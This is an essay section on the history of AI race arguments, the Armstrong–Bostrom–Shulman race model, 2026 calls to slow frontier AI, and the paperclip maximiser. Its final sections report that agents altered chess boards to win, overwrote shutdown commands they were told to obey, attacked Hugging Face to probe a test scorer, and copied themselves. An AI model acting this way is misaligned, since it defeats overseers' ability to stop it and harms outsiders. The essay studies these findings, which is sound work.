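Yudkowsky did not expect to lose, however. When a commenter asked how he could afford to keep doing research while his competitors built as fast as they could, he answered that people careless enough to try building an AI without understanding Friendliness were unlikely to be clever enough to succeed. Anyone with enough ability, he thought, would see the problem as he had and stop. He called this the last thread "on which our doom now hangs". A later reader objected that very able people can be willing to risk other people's lives, or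 can work for institutions that push them to, and gave oil company executives as an example. Since then, companies have built highly capable AI systems without the exact theory that Yudkowsky considered necessary. These systems may still fall short of the machine he was talking about, but their builders have got a good deal further with careless methods than he expected.

In a blog post from August 2009, quoted on the LessWrong page *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI*, Legg wrote that he thought betting everything on one provably correct design would mean "almost certain failure". He instead proposed a parent company that would fund several promising teams, drop those that made no progress, and work on general ideas about safety in the background. When one team began to make serious progress, the company would concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible. In a talk that October,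 according to *Halloween nightmare scenario early 2020s* (2009), Legg suggested that the theory of Friendly AI would probably not be ready when people needed it. The scenario in the title was that somebody would build a superintelligence in the 2020s without that theory.

By 2012 this pessimism was common even among people who took Friendly AI seriously. In the comments on *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a LessWrong post on strategy, someone involved with Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute said his main disagreement with the Singularity Institute was that he believed nobody could build a Friendly AI in time. Another commenter asked why he called this a disagreement, and who at the Institute thought otherwise. The first commenter wanted to steer dangerous projects towards "oracles", machines that only answer questions, because researchers could at least experiment with them. The second replied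 that this would achieve little if somebody else built a less restricted machine soon afterwards.

### Amodei's doubt

A year earlier, Dario Amodei, who would later head one of the leading AI companies, had questioned the terms of the whole argument. On 10 May 2011, three years before he started working on AI, he joined a phone call that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had made to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the Singularity Institute. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) is an edited, paraphrased transcript, so the wording may not be exactly what each man said.

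Tallinn put the chance that an AI disaster would kill everyone in double digits, and compared the Institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei was willing to be cautious about dangerous possibilities, but he found the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI so vague that they probably "won't apply at all to what actually happens". He thought there might be no bomb, or one very different from what Tallinn imagined, and that attempts to defuse it might even set it off. He also wondered whether a company such as Google or Facebook would soon change everyone's understanding of intelligence and make the Institute's research irrelevant.

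Amodei was partly right. A language model that helps people with most requests but sometimes tries to sabotage safety research is neither clearly Friendly nor clearly unFriendly. But even if that sharp distinction is too crude, developers still have to find out whether a more capable model will do what they intended, which is most of what Yudkowsky was asking about.

After the call, Karnofsky and Tallinn continued by email. Karnofsky described an AI that works like Google Maps. You tell it your goal, and it works out which actions would achieve it and shows them to you, but doesn't carry them out. He thought the main danger was a greedy or malicious owner, who could use such a machine to design superweapons and might need only a week's head start to take over the world. He thought research on Friendliness would not help much in that case. He also said he would not trust a method for making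 a self-modifying AI Friendly, even if people had thoroughly checked it.

Tallinn conceded that Friendliness research would do little once the world had reached that point, but it might prevent the situation by making it more likely that somebody built a Friendly AI first. He therefore still held a milder form of the race argument. He had counted between two and five research groups that cared about safety, and he wanted many more. He also thought competition would be dangerous. If several groups owned such machines, each would be under pressure to make its own as powerful as possible, keep it running as much as possible and sabotage the others.

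### A mathematical model of the race

Carl Shulman had also commented below Yudkowsky's 2008 essay. He thought it could be right to cut back on some precautions to beat a more reckless rival, but that the argument goes wrong when people apply it in a biased way. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) wrote about what might follow if AI could replace people in almost every field, including AI research. Bostrom joined them for a short paper on how competition would affect safety. According to MIRI, Shulman worked on it while he was a research fellow there, so an organisation that had set out to win the race also helped to analyse its dangers. A journal version, *Racing to the precipice* (2016), appeared in *AI and Society*.

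The model in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, has a number of teams, n, all trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and µ. Each also chooses how safe to be, s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

c − s

and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. If µ is large, the ablest team will usually win whatever precautions it takes. If µ is small, a team can overtake an abler one by being reckless.

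Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the teams do not mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, and when e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs.

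Take two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1, neither of which knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Suppose that both choose a safety level of 0.80. Each has a 50 per cent chance of winning, and its AI would then be safe 80 per cent of the time, so its expected value is 0.5 × 0.80, or 0.400. If one of them cuts its safety to 0.79, its chance of winning rises to about 51 per cent and its expected value to about 0.403. It has a reason to make the cut, its rival has a reason to follow, and both then have a reason to cut again. They stop at

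s = µ ÷ (e × n) = 1 ÷ (1 × 2) = 0.5

because from there a further cut costs a team more than it gains. The world now has a 50 per cent chance of disaster, though neither team wanted one.

If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, its best choice in this example is a safety level equal to half its capability. The more capable team wins. The higher of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages two-thirds, so the winner's AI is safe only a third of the time. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader sets its safety level equal to its lead, because any more could let the follower win by abandoning all precautions. The gap between two such numbers averages one-third, which gives the same risk. The table shows how changing one feature of the example at a time affects the chance of disaster.

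| Example | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Three teams instead of two | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| Half the enmity (e = ½) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Capability matters more (µ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Enmity and a third team have the effects most people would expect, but adding teams does not always increase the risk. If µ is 10, e is 1 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is about 1.3 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

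Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams that know nothing about anyone's capability are always at least as safe as teams that know something. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to hurry. Knowing only their own capability can make teams more or less safe than knowing everyone's, depending on the other numbers, as the last two rows show. Armstrong and colleagues thought ignorance was fairly realistic in 2013, since organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be.

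They recommended building trust between groups, merging projects and agreeing on common aims, writing that "Friendly teams make friendly AIs." They also suggested that teams might sometimes keep their knowledge to themselves, but acknowledged that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

If the two teams in the first example agreed to complete safety, each would have an expected value of 0.50, instead of 0.25 in an open race. But a team that secretly cut its safety to about 0.82 could raise its own expected value to 0.54, while its honest partner's fell to 0.33. Cheating gains surprisingly little, but enough that each team would want a way to check what the other is doing.

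Yudkowsky would object to the model's assumption that any team can make its AI completely safe by going slowly enough. He had come to believe that nobody knew how to make a superintelligence safe at any speed. If he was right, slowing down helps a team only if it uses the time to learn how to make its AI safe. The model also assumes that teams know exactly how dangerous their own AI is. Teams that underestimate the danger will take fewer precautions than these figures suggest.

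### Careful people at the front

The founders of the three best-known AI companies all thought it mattered who was in the lead, but none of them tried to carry out Yudkowsky's original plan. According to TIME, Legg met Demis Hassabis at University College London in 2009, and the two founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman the following year. They intended to build AGI and use it to solve humanity's problems. Legg has since led the company's work on AGI safety, and he leads its AGI Safety Council (Google DeepMind, 2025). He did not create the parent company he had described on his blog, but he did work on safety inside a project that had a chance of being first, as he had told Yudkowsky somebody should.

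OpenAI's founders were worried about DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. In a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, which later came out in court, Sam Altman wrote that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. OpenAI's 2018 charter made a more public-spirited version of the argument, saying that the company had to be at the cutting edge of AI because advocating safety would not be enough. Unlike Yudkowsky's early writings, the charter also promised that if another careful project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. That promise would remove the pressure to cut precautions to beat such a rival, but only if OpenAI agreed that the rival was careful enough.

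Amodei worked at OpenAI before he and several colleagues left to found Anthropic. He said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series Dario Amodei Anthropic* that they left because they "didn't feel that the leadership there was taking these things seriously". He described the next four years as almost a side-by-side experiment in two ways of doing things. One weakness of that experiment is that the companies are competitors, and each affects how fast the other goes.

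In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explained Anthropic's purpose by arguing that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too quickly would be reckless. He called the company's approach a "middle way". Anthropic would show that a careful company could also succeed commercially, and so make its competitors compete on safety, which he called a "race to the top".

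This differs from the argument of 2001, in which the careful project had to finish first, because a company can influence its rivals from second place. In the invented example given earlier, a careful project also did far more good by persuading a reckless rival to take care than by beating it. But OpenAI began because its founders did not trust Google, and Anthropic began because its founders did not trust OpenAI's leaders. Each time, people worried about a race added another team to it. In the simplest version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding a team raises the risk. However, the model assumes that all teams have the same attitude to safety and that none can set an example, which is what Amodei was counting on Anthropic to do. Whether Anthropic made the race safer depends on how its influence on other companies' precautions compares with its influence on their speed, and nobody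 can observe what those companies would have done without it.

### Halt or slow down?

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which called for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. They believed that no company could build one safely with anything like current methods, so it made no difference whether the careful people finished first. Yudkowsky had once considered such a halt impossible, but he now thought that going on without one was so certain to be fatal that governments had to attempt it.

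The practical case for a halt is also stronger than it was in 2002. As Leitl expected, companies now train their most capable models in huge, conspicuous data centres full of specialised chips, which inspectors could look for. Yudkowsky's other objection, that the most scrupulous people would be the first to stop, still applies to any agreement that leaves somebody out.

The leaders of the AI companies did not go that far, but in 2026 some of them began to call for slower development. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that the problem was that politics moved too slowly. He compared it to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. In July the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* called for pacing the development of frontier AI. By September Amodei also wanted the industry to slow down. "We must slow the pace at which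 we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote, adding that progress would still seem fast.

Two developments had changed Amodei's mind, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, the feedback loop that Good and Yudkowsky had predicted. And OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their assigned task, in an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei warned that within six to twelve months, more capable agents behaving the same way could set up lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well.

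He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law got in the way. Finally, the democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

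The evaluators matter most if the companies are in the situation that Armstrong and colleagues described. A company that can see its rival's precautions has less reason to fear cheating. Under the model, there is no reason to keep precautions secret, but there is a reason to be careful with news about capabilities, because a company may hurry if it learns that its rival is just behind. Evaluators who work inside several companies would need to report on the precautions without revealing which company is ahead.

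Altman agreed that the industry should "pace the frontier" and said that OpenAI would let in evaluators too. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a commentary in Alberto's newsletter, also lists Musk and Hassabis among the supporters. However, Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could decide not to release what they developed. Holding back new products would protect the public from their misuse, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI's agents carried out during an experiment.

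Governments were less enthusiastic. President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", repeating the race argument but omitting its concern for safety. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, saw Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI with technological barriers and keep China out of global governance. Alberto quoted both and doubted that the plan would succeed. He also noted that some readers suspected a marketing ploy before Anthropic's public share offering, and that others thought pacing was nowhere near enough.

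Amodei had given the Chinese newspaper some grounds for its complaint. He insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supported restrictions on selling China advanced chips and the equipment to make them. In June, The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook for the AI age* had already criticised him for treating cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies against autocracies. His position resembles Bill Hibbard's 2003 argument that a government could regulate its own projects and still win if it also handicapped the outlaws.

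How long American companies can pause depends on how far ahead they are, as Yudkowsky pointed out in 2001. With a two-year lead over China, they could spend an extra year on safety and stay ahead, but with a six-month lead they could not. Export controls may lengthen the lead, but they also give China a reason to treat the whole proposal as hostile, and Amodei needs China's cooperation for his third step. In the model's terms, he would gain time but increase enmity.

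Another objection to delay has nothing to do with China. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he has written that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If he is right about the benefits, a delay of a year or two would mean many more deaths. He accepts this because he thinks the extra time would greatly reduce the chance of something much worse, but someone who sees little danger in AI would not have that reason to accept it.

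In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and listed what Anthropic had done voluntarily to follow them. He also returned to why he had gone into AI. He thought the size of the risk depended on the choices of the people who built AI and the societies that governed it, although people had talked as if the probability of disaster were fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with him about how much those choices can achieve at present. They do not think a careful company can make a superintelligence safe until somebody understands how to do it. Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion about his own project in 2002.

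## How did the paperclip maximiser become a standard illustration, and how well does it fit current AI?

The paperclip maximiser spread separately from the race argument and reached people who had never heard of SL4 or Friendly AI. SL4's subscribers soon stopped explaining it. Yudkowsky and Keith Henson discussed it in February 2004 as something everyone on the list knew, and subscribers did the same in messages that June.

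In the February exchange, the paperclip example let Henson and Yudkowsky discuss how a machine would pursue a goal without first arguing about whether the goal was a good one. Henson imagined two copies of an AI, several million light years apart, that each have to steer a galaxy to avoid a collision. If both dodge the same way, the galaxies still collide. Yudkowsky suggested that both copies keep the same simple "reference mind" and give it only the information they share, so that it produces the same plan in both places. This works equally well whether the AI's goal is to make paperclips or to help people.

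### From a mailing list to a computer game

LessWrong dates Yudkowsky's essay *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* to 3 September 2008. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The players are usually described as two arrested criminals. Yudkowsky thought readers felt some sympathy for the other prisoner and so never felt the full temptation to defect. He replaced the prisoners with humanity and a paperclip maximiser, which need each other's help to produce a substance that can either cure a fatal disease or make paperclips.

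| | The machine cooperates | The machine defects |
|---|---|---|
| Humans cooperate | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | No lives, 3 paperclips |
| Humans defect | 3 billion lives, no paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

In his essay on the prisoner's dilemma, Yudkowsky needed an opponent whose gains would mean nothing to his readers, so he used a paperclip maximiser. The essay doesn't discuss how anyone might build one. Humans save an extra billion lives by defecting, whatever the maximiser does. But if both sides reason this way and defect, humans save one billion people instead of the two billion they would save if both cooperated.

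The paperclip maximiser also became a running joke on LessWrong, where a user called Clippy played one that had not become superintelligent and was trying to talk to humans. A Facebook page, Clippius Maximus, commented on the news from the same point of view. LessWrong's more serious reference entry suggested that a machine of roughly human intelligence might begin by collecting paperclips, or by earning money to buy them. It might later take over without an intelligence explosion, if society had already handed most of its work to machines.

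Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) summarised the Singularity Institute's views for newcomers in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* without mentioning paperclips. Under the heading "Indifference, Not Malice", they dismissed the idea that robots would rebel out of a primate-like resentment of their low status. They argued instead that people need scarce resources for which an AI might have other uses. Where Bostrom had used paperclips, they described an AI that had developed under evolutionary pressure and preferred to spend its resources on reproducing. To explain why a machine would protect its goal, they said that Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people. They wrote that they were interested in analysis and "not storytelling", which may be why they left the paperclips out.

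A writer asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson whether an AI with no capacity for empathy would be a psychopath, and therefore a predator. In *Enough with Bell's Theorem. New topic*, Aaronson answered with the example of the paperclip maximiser, which he credited to Yudkowsky. He wrote that it would destroy the Earth to get more iron, but that "psychopath" suited it no better than it would suit a nuclear weapon, because the word suggests a departure from human norms, which had never applied to the maximiser.

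Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the example to a much larger audience. Bostrom used paperclips to illustrate what he called "infrastructure profusion", in which a machine turns much of the reachable universe into equipment for achieving some goal. The book grew out of a single chapter in a planned book about catastrophic risks, as Ough recounts in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025). Bill Gates and Elon Musk publicly praised *Superintelligence*, and Sam Altman called it the best thing he had seen on the dangers of AI. Musk and Altman helped to found OpenAI in 2015.

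In June 2016 The Economist used the paperclip maximiser in an article headlined "Frankenstein's paperclips" to illustrate the fear that AI would run out of control. The magazine reported that people in the industry did not share this fear, then turned to other ethical worries.

The game designer Frank Lantz released *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game in which the player plays the AI, in October 2017. The player starts by clicking a button to make one paperclip at a time, then uses money from sales to buy machines that make them automatically. Eventually the player uses up the Earth and sends out probes to convert the rest of the universe into paperclips. Many players spend hours raising a number they know is worthless. This shows that a mind can see that a goal is pointless and still work hard at it, although players can stop when they get bored.

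LessWrong now lists 42 posts about the example, written between 2008 and 2025. Thirteen of them are from 2023, the first full year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and no other year has more than three. Users decide which posts belong on the list, so the count is only a rough measure of interest. Interest still seems to have risen just as people were getting used to AI systems that behave very little like a paperclip maximiser.

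### How the story changed

In 2003 Bostrom blamed a mistake in designing the machine's goals, without explaining why anyone had built it. In *Superintelligence* he had the machine manage production in a factory. By 2025 the two versions had merged. Ough describes an AI tasked with improving a paperclip factory's output, then quotes Bostrom's words from 2003 about what happens to the Earth. In *Let's make paperclips!*, Venkat Arun, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, asks readers to imagine giving a capable AI the single objective of making as many paperclips as possible.

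The factory setting makes the story easier to believe, because people can see why somebody would want more paperclips. But it also makes the disaster look like the result of a badly worded order, so listeners suggest a better one, such as "make 10,000 a day and don't hurt anybody". The manager of a real factory can also cancel an order, whereas a machine whose final goal is paperclips has a reason to stop anyone from doing so. In the version Yudkowsky later said he had meant, the machine picks up its goal in training, not from an order that someone could reword.

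Gwern's short story *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World*, from March 2022, moved the example into a machine learning laboratory. A tired researcher starts one more experiment to satisfy a reviewer. The experiment evolves programs to play simulated games by keeping changes that increase their reward, and nobody involved has asked for paperclips. The resulting AI has read about paperclip maximisers on the internet and considers that it might be one. The title refers to Clippy, the animated paperclip that offered unwanted help to Microsoft Office users.

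Language models are trained on huge amounts of online text, including many years of discussion about paperclip maximisers. If a model produces text about acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, this might come from reasoning that doing so would help it, or from imitating a character in its training data. A model imitating such a character could still do damage, but its behaviour would be poor evidence for Bostrom's theory of why machines seek power.

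Retellings have also tended to drop Bostrom's qualifications about when the reasons for seeking resources or staying in existence might not hold. *Institutional AI* (2026) presents these aims as appearing in advanced systems "regardless of final objectives". It argues that even a machine that only calculates the digits of π would have reasons to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate threats. This example works well in place of paperclips because the task is endless and arbitrary. But a machine that is weak, or has rivals, might calculate more digits by avoiding conflict.

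Some writers now use the paperclips as little more than a figure of speech. In *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, Hanania expects a superintelligence to seek control over people whatever its goals are. His main question is whether he and everyone he cares about will "end up as paperclips", by which he simply means die.

### Companies and recommendation systems

People were comparing companies to single-minded organisms before the first known mention of paperclips. In August 1999, Paul Hughes wrote on the Extropians list that governments and corporations exist to perpetuate themselves. He asked when a corporation had ever minded laying off 20,000 workers while its share price was rising, and compared this with his own indifference to losing a few blood cells. Later writers could use the paperclip maximiser to make the same comparison. LessWrong lists a 2018 post that calls algorithmic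 trading a central example of AI risk, and a 2021 post in which the finance columnist Matt Levine spots a real-life paperclip maximiser in Reddit.

The comparison between a company and the paperclip maximiser works well in one respect, because a company can harm people without anyone in it wishing them ill. But even a ruthless company needs employees, customers and permission to operate. Its managers have other interests, and a court can make it pay for the harm it does. The paperclip maximiser is frightening because it needs none of these people. A company becomes more like it to the extent that it can replace its workers and ignore the law.

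A recommendation system matches part of the example more closely. Suppose a website chooses videos to maximise viewing time. A calm video keeps the average viewer for six minutes and an infuriating one for nine, so the system recommends the second, even if viewers would later say they wished they had watched the first. The system follows this misspecified goal without liking or disliking the viewers. But it doesn't resist when an engineer replaces it, and the company, not the system, buys more servers to show more videos. Hanania treats the political divisions that social media algorithms aggravate as an alignment problem too, though a much smaller one than extinction.

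Yudkowsky had wanted people to stop reasoning from films like the *Terminator* series, but one of Aaronson's readers used his example to explain Skynet, the computer in those films. The reader thought of Skynet as a paperclip maximiser for security, which attacks people because it can't rely on their loyalty.

### What the absurdity cost

The paperclip example is easy to remember because paperclips are so trivial compared with the loss of everything else. The argument would also work with the goal of curing cancer, since, as LessWrong points out, killing everyone instantly would eliminate the disease, but the contrast would be weaker.

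The same triviality led some able people to reject the example. In a comment under Aaronson's post, the mathematician and Fields medallist Timothy Gowers agreed that human categories might not fit an intelligent robot, but he did not believe that a highly intelligent machine could have only one concern. He asked what, apart from a serious lack of intelligence, would stop it from wondering why it cared so much about paperclips. According to a reader's comment on *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, Ben Goertzel also doubted that anyone could design an intelligent AI with one all-consuming interest.

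Aaronson suggested imagining that the machine feels the robot equivalent of an orgasm whenever it makes a paperclip. He noted that most intelligent people do not reason themselves out of wanting sex, even when there are many more interesting things to do. This explained why an intelligent machine might keep wanting to make paperclips, but Gowers replied that it also made the machine comparable with a human being, which the example was supposed to rule out. Aaronson agreed that such a machine would be no harder to understand than a person with a very unusual fetish.

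He saw this as a general problem. A storyteller has to give an alien mind a recognisable motive to make it believable, but that makes it less alien. He had the same trouble with journalists who wanted simple mechanical pictures of a quantum computer. The paperclip maximiser was meant to stop people from imagining machines as human, but it is hard to describe without the words "wants" and "cares". Anyone who takes those words literally will picture a fanatic and reasonably ask why it never gets tired of paperclips.

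Arun also objects to the usual picture of a lifeless universe full of metal. A civilisation devoted to paperclips would need mines, spacecraft and enormous amounts of energy, and so a great deal of science. It might even need play and art to keep its machines inventive. He points out that natural selection favours only reproduction, yet it produced music and friendship.

He also doubts that the machines would keep making paperclips unless a central authority forced them to. Machines that put a little more effort into copying themselves, and a little less into paperclips, would eventually outnumber the others. If one machine in a million had this defect, and such machines multiplied 1 per cent faster in each generation, they would catch up with the rest after about 1,400 generations. A central authority could destroy them, as a body destroys cancerous cells, but it might miss some. Bostrom's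 machine would foresee the problem and check its copies carefully, so Arun's argument is strongest when no single machine is in charge. He acknowledges that humans would be dead either way.

### Understanding a wish and being moved by it

The example seems to fit language models badly. Someone who asks one how to raise a paperclip factory's output will get suggestions about maintenance and waste, without having to specify that the plan must not destroy the town. The model learned to predict human writing and was then trained to be helpful, so it has absorbed much of what people take for granted. It will also write a poem as readily as a production schedule, and it is not trying to maximise the number of paperclips.

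This is a strong objection to the factory version, in which the machine takes an ordinary request too literally. Some people hope for more than an AI that understands requests well. A comment on *Varieties of Doom* suggests that a superintelligence made of cooperating parts, as human minds and societies are, would tend to see other minds it can talk to as something like relatives. The commenter admits that this is no guarantee, since people aren't kind to everyone either.

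The usual reply is that understanding a wish is different from being motivated to fulfil it, a distinction that came up in the dispute over Hibbard's smiles. People know that natural selection shaped them to leave descendants, but knowing this doesn't make them want to, and many use contraception. A language model could similarly understand what its developers want without being motivated to do it.

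SL4's members had argued about something similar in August 2005. *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)*, a message to the list, imagines an AI that can choose which experiences it will find pleasurable, rather than asking what already feels good. It calls the first time an AI does this the hinge point in the history of the solar system. On this view, an AI that understood its own motives would no longer be bound by them. But it would have to choose new motives by its old standards, so a paperclip maximiser with this power would choose to enjoy making paperclips.

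*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) claims that systems built on optimisation can produce output that respects a norm without the norm governing what they do. One of the failures it describes is "boundary trading", in which a system treats a firm limit as one more consideration to weigh against others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system gives finishing a job a value of 8 and breaking a rule a value of −10. If finishing the job requires breaking the rule, the system obeys the rule and leaves the job unfinished. If the job's value rises to 12, it breaks the rule. An observer who had seen the system handle only low-value jobs could not distinguish it from one that would never break the rule.

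That is a good reason to test models when a lot is at stake, but a weaker reason to conclude that no optimising system can be trusted, since a large enough penalty would keep the system obedient in every situation it meets. People also make exceptions to their principles when they have enough to gain or lose, and others still trust them after learning roughly how much that takes.

### How wrong does a goal have to be?

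According to LessWrong, seemingly small deviations from human values could mean losing most of what matters. If this is true of every deviation, a language model that understands people very well, but imperfectly, would be almost as dangerous as a paperclip maximiser. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a short proof of when small errors stay small.

Let S be the score that a machine maximises and H the real value of a plan to people. Suppose that for every plan the machine could choose, S and H differ by no more than ε. The machine picks the plan with the highest S. The most that people can lose, compared with the plan that is best for them, is then

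2 × ε

If ε is 1 and the best plan for people has a real value of 90, that plan must score at least 89. The machine chooses the plan with the highest score, so its plan also scores at least 89. A plan's real value can be at most 1 below its score, so the machine's plan is worth at least 88. However good the machine is at searching, its plan is at most 2 points worse for people than the best one.

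The proof depends on the words "every plan". When a factory chooses between ordinary production schedules, the paperclip count may measure what its owner wants fairly accurately. But under a plan that dismantles the Earth, the count rises enormously while the real value collapses. A more capable machine can reach more of these strange plans, where an error that looked tiny in tests can be huge. A better understanding of people, such as language models have, should make the error small over a wider range of plans, but nobody has shown that it is small over all of them. Even a badly wrong goal does not prove that humanity would die, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also points out, because the machine would still need the power to carry out its plan.

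*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a harmless but real case of optimisation in the wrong direction. An automatic process rewrote an AI agent's instructions and kept the versions that an AI judge scored highly. One of the agent's duties was to flag missing tax clauses. A bug mislabelled one test case, so a correct warning counted as a false alarm. The process treated the warnings as the fault to fix and removed the tax rules from the instructions, which raised the agent's score but made its work worse.

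The process built on a single wrong score that would have been easy to ignore on its own. The paperclip example fits current systems best in this respect, since a machine can work steadily towards a bad target without hostility. The idea that the machine would also seek resources and protect itself needs separate evidence.

### Testing for the paperclip maximiser's methods

Even an ordinary goal can give a machine a reason to stay switched on. *Institutional AI* cites a mathematical result that, in environments with certain symmetries, the best course of action tends to involve seeking power. Suppose, for example, that switching a machine off leads to one outcome, while leaving it on lets it choose among three others. If its goal ranks the four outcomes at random, there is a three in four chance that it has a reason to stay on, because its favourite outcome requires it. If a running machine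 could choose among 99 outcomes, the chance would be 99 in 100.

This is an average over every possible goal, so Goertzel's objection to random goals applies. Developers could be training models towards the unusual goals that are compatible with being switched off, and only experiments can show how far they have succeeded.

In one experiment, AI agents played chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on scheming AI with earlier attempts to teach language to apes, reports that the agents occasionally altered the board in their own favour, especially when the researchers had told them that they could not win by normal play. This recalls Steve Omohundro's chess robot, and the objection that a chess program searches only through chess moves. These agents could also change the record of the game, so they were not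 limited to making moves. But they cheated within one game and did not seek more computers. Telling them that they could not win by normal play may also have hinted that they should cheat.

According to a report METR published in August 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, mainly to find out how the scorer in their test worked. The attack resembles the paperclip example because it harmed outsiders for a narrow aim that had nothing to do with them, but it was very far from a takeover of the world.

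Other researchers have tested whether models resist being switched off. *Lessons from a Chimp* describes an experiment in which models worked through a series of maths problems and were told halfway through to shut themselves down. Sometimes they overwrote the shutdown command, even when the researchers had explicitly told them not to. A model that does this may be protecting itself so that it can finish the problems, as Bostrom's theory predicts. Or it may have learned in training that finishing a task brings a reward, and treat the shutdown as another obstacle. Researchers could partly separate these explanations by sending the instruction after the last problem, because a model that still resisted would not be doing so to finish the maths.

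He and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, asked whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue aims like these. In one case, a model tasked with making money turned to copying itself. This fits the theory well, since more copies could earn more money, but a single case cannot show how often models do this.

The prompt can also suggest the idea of survival to a model. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) uses a simulation that tries to avoid this. Eight models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families control agents that move around a grid looking for energy. An agent uses 1 unit per step to stay still, 2 to move and 150 to reproduce, and it dies when it has no energy left. The researchers describe the surroundings and the possible actions, but they never tell the agents to survive. Reproduction competes with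 survival because the same 150 units would let an agent stay still for 150 steps or move 75 times.

Even when its instructions don't mention survival, a language model has read about many games and stories in which creatures search for food, so an agent that heads for the nearest energy may be continuing a familiar kind of story. A better test of Bostrom's theory would give the agent a goal that it could achieve only by running out of energy. An agent with a survival instinct would hesitate, whereas a paperclip maximiser would give itself up at once if that produced one more paperclip, because it values its own existence only for the paperclips it can make.
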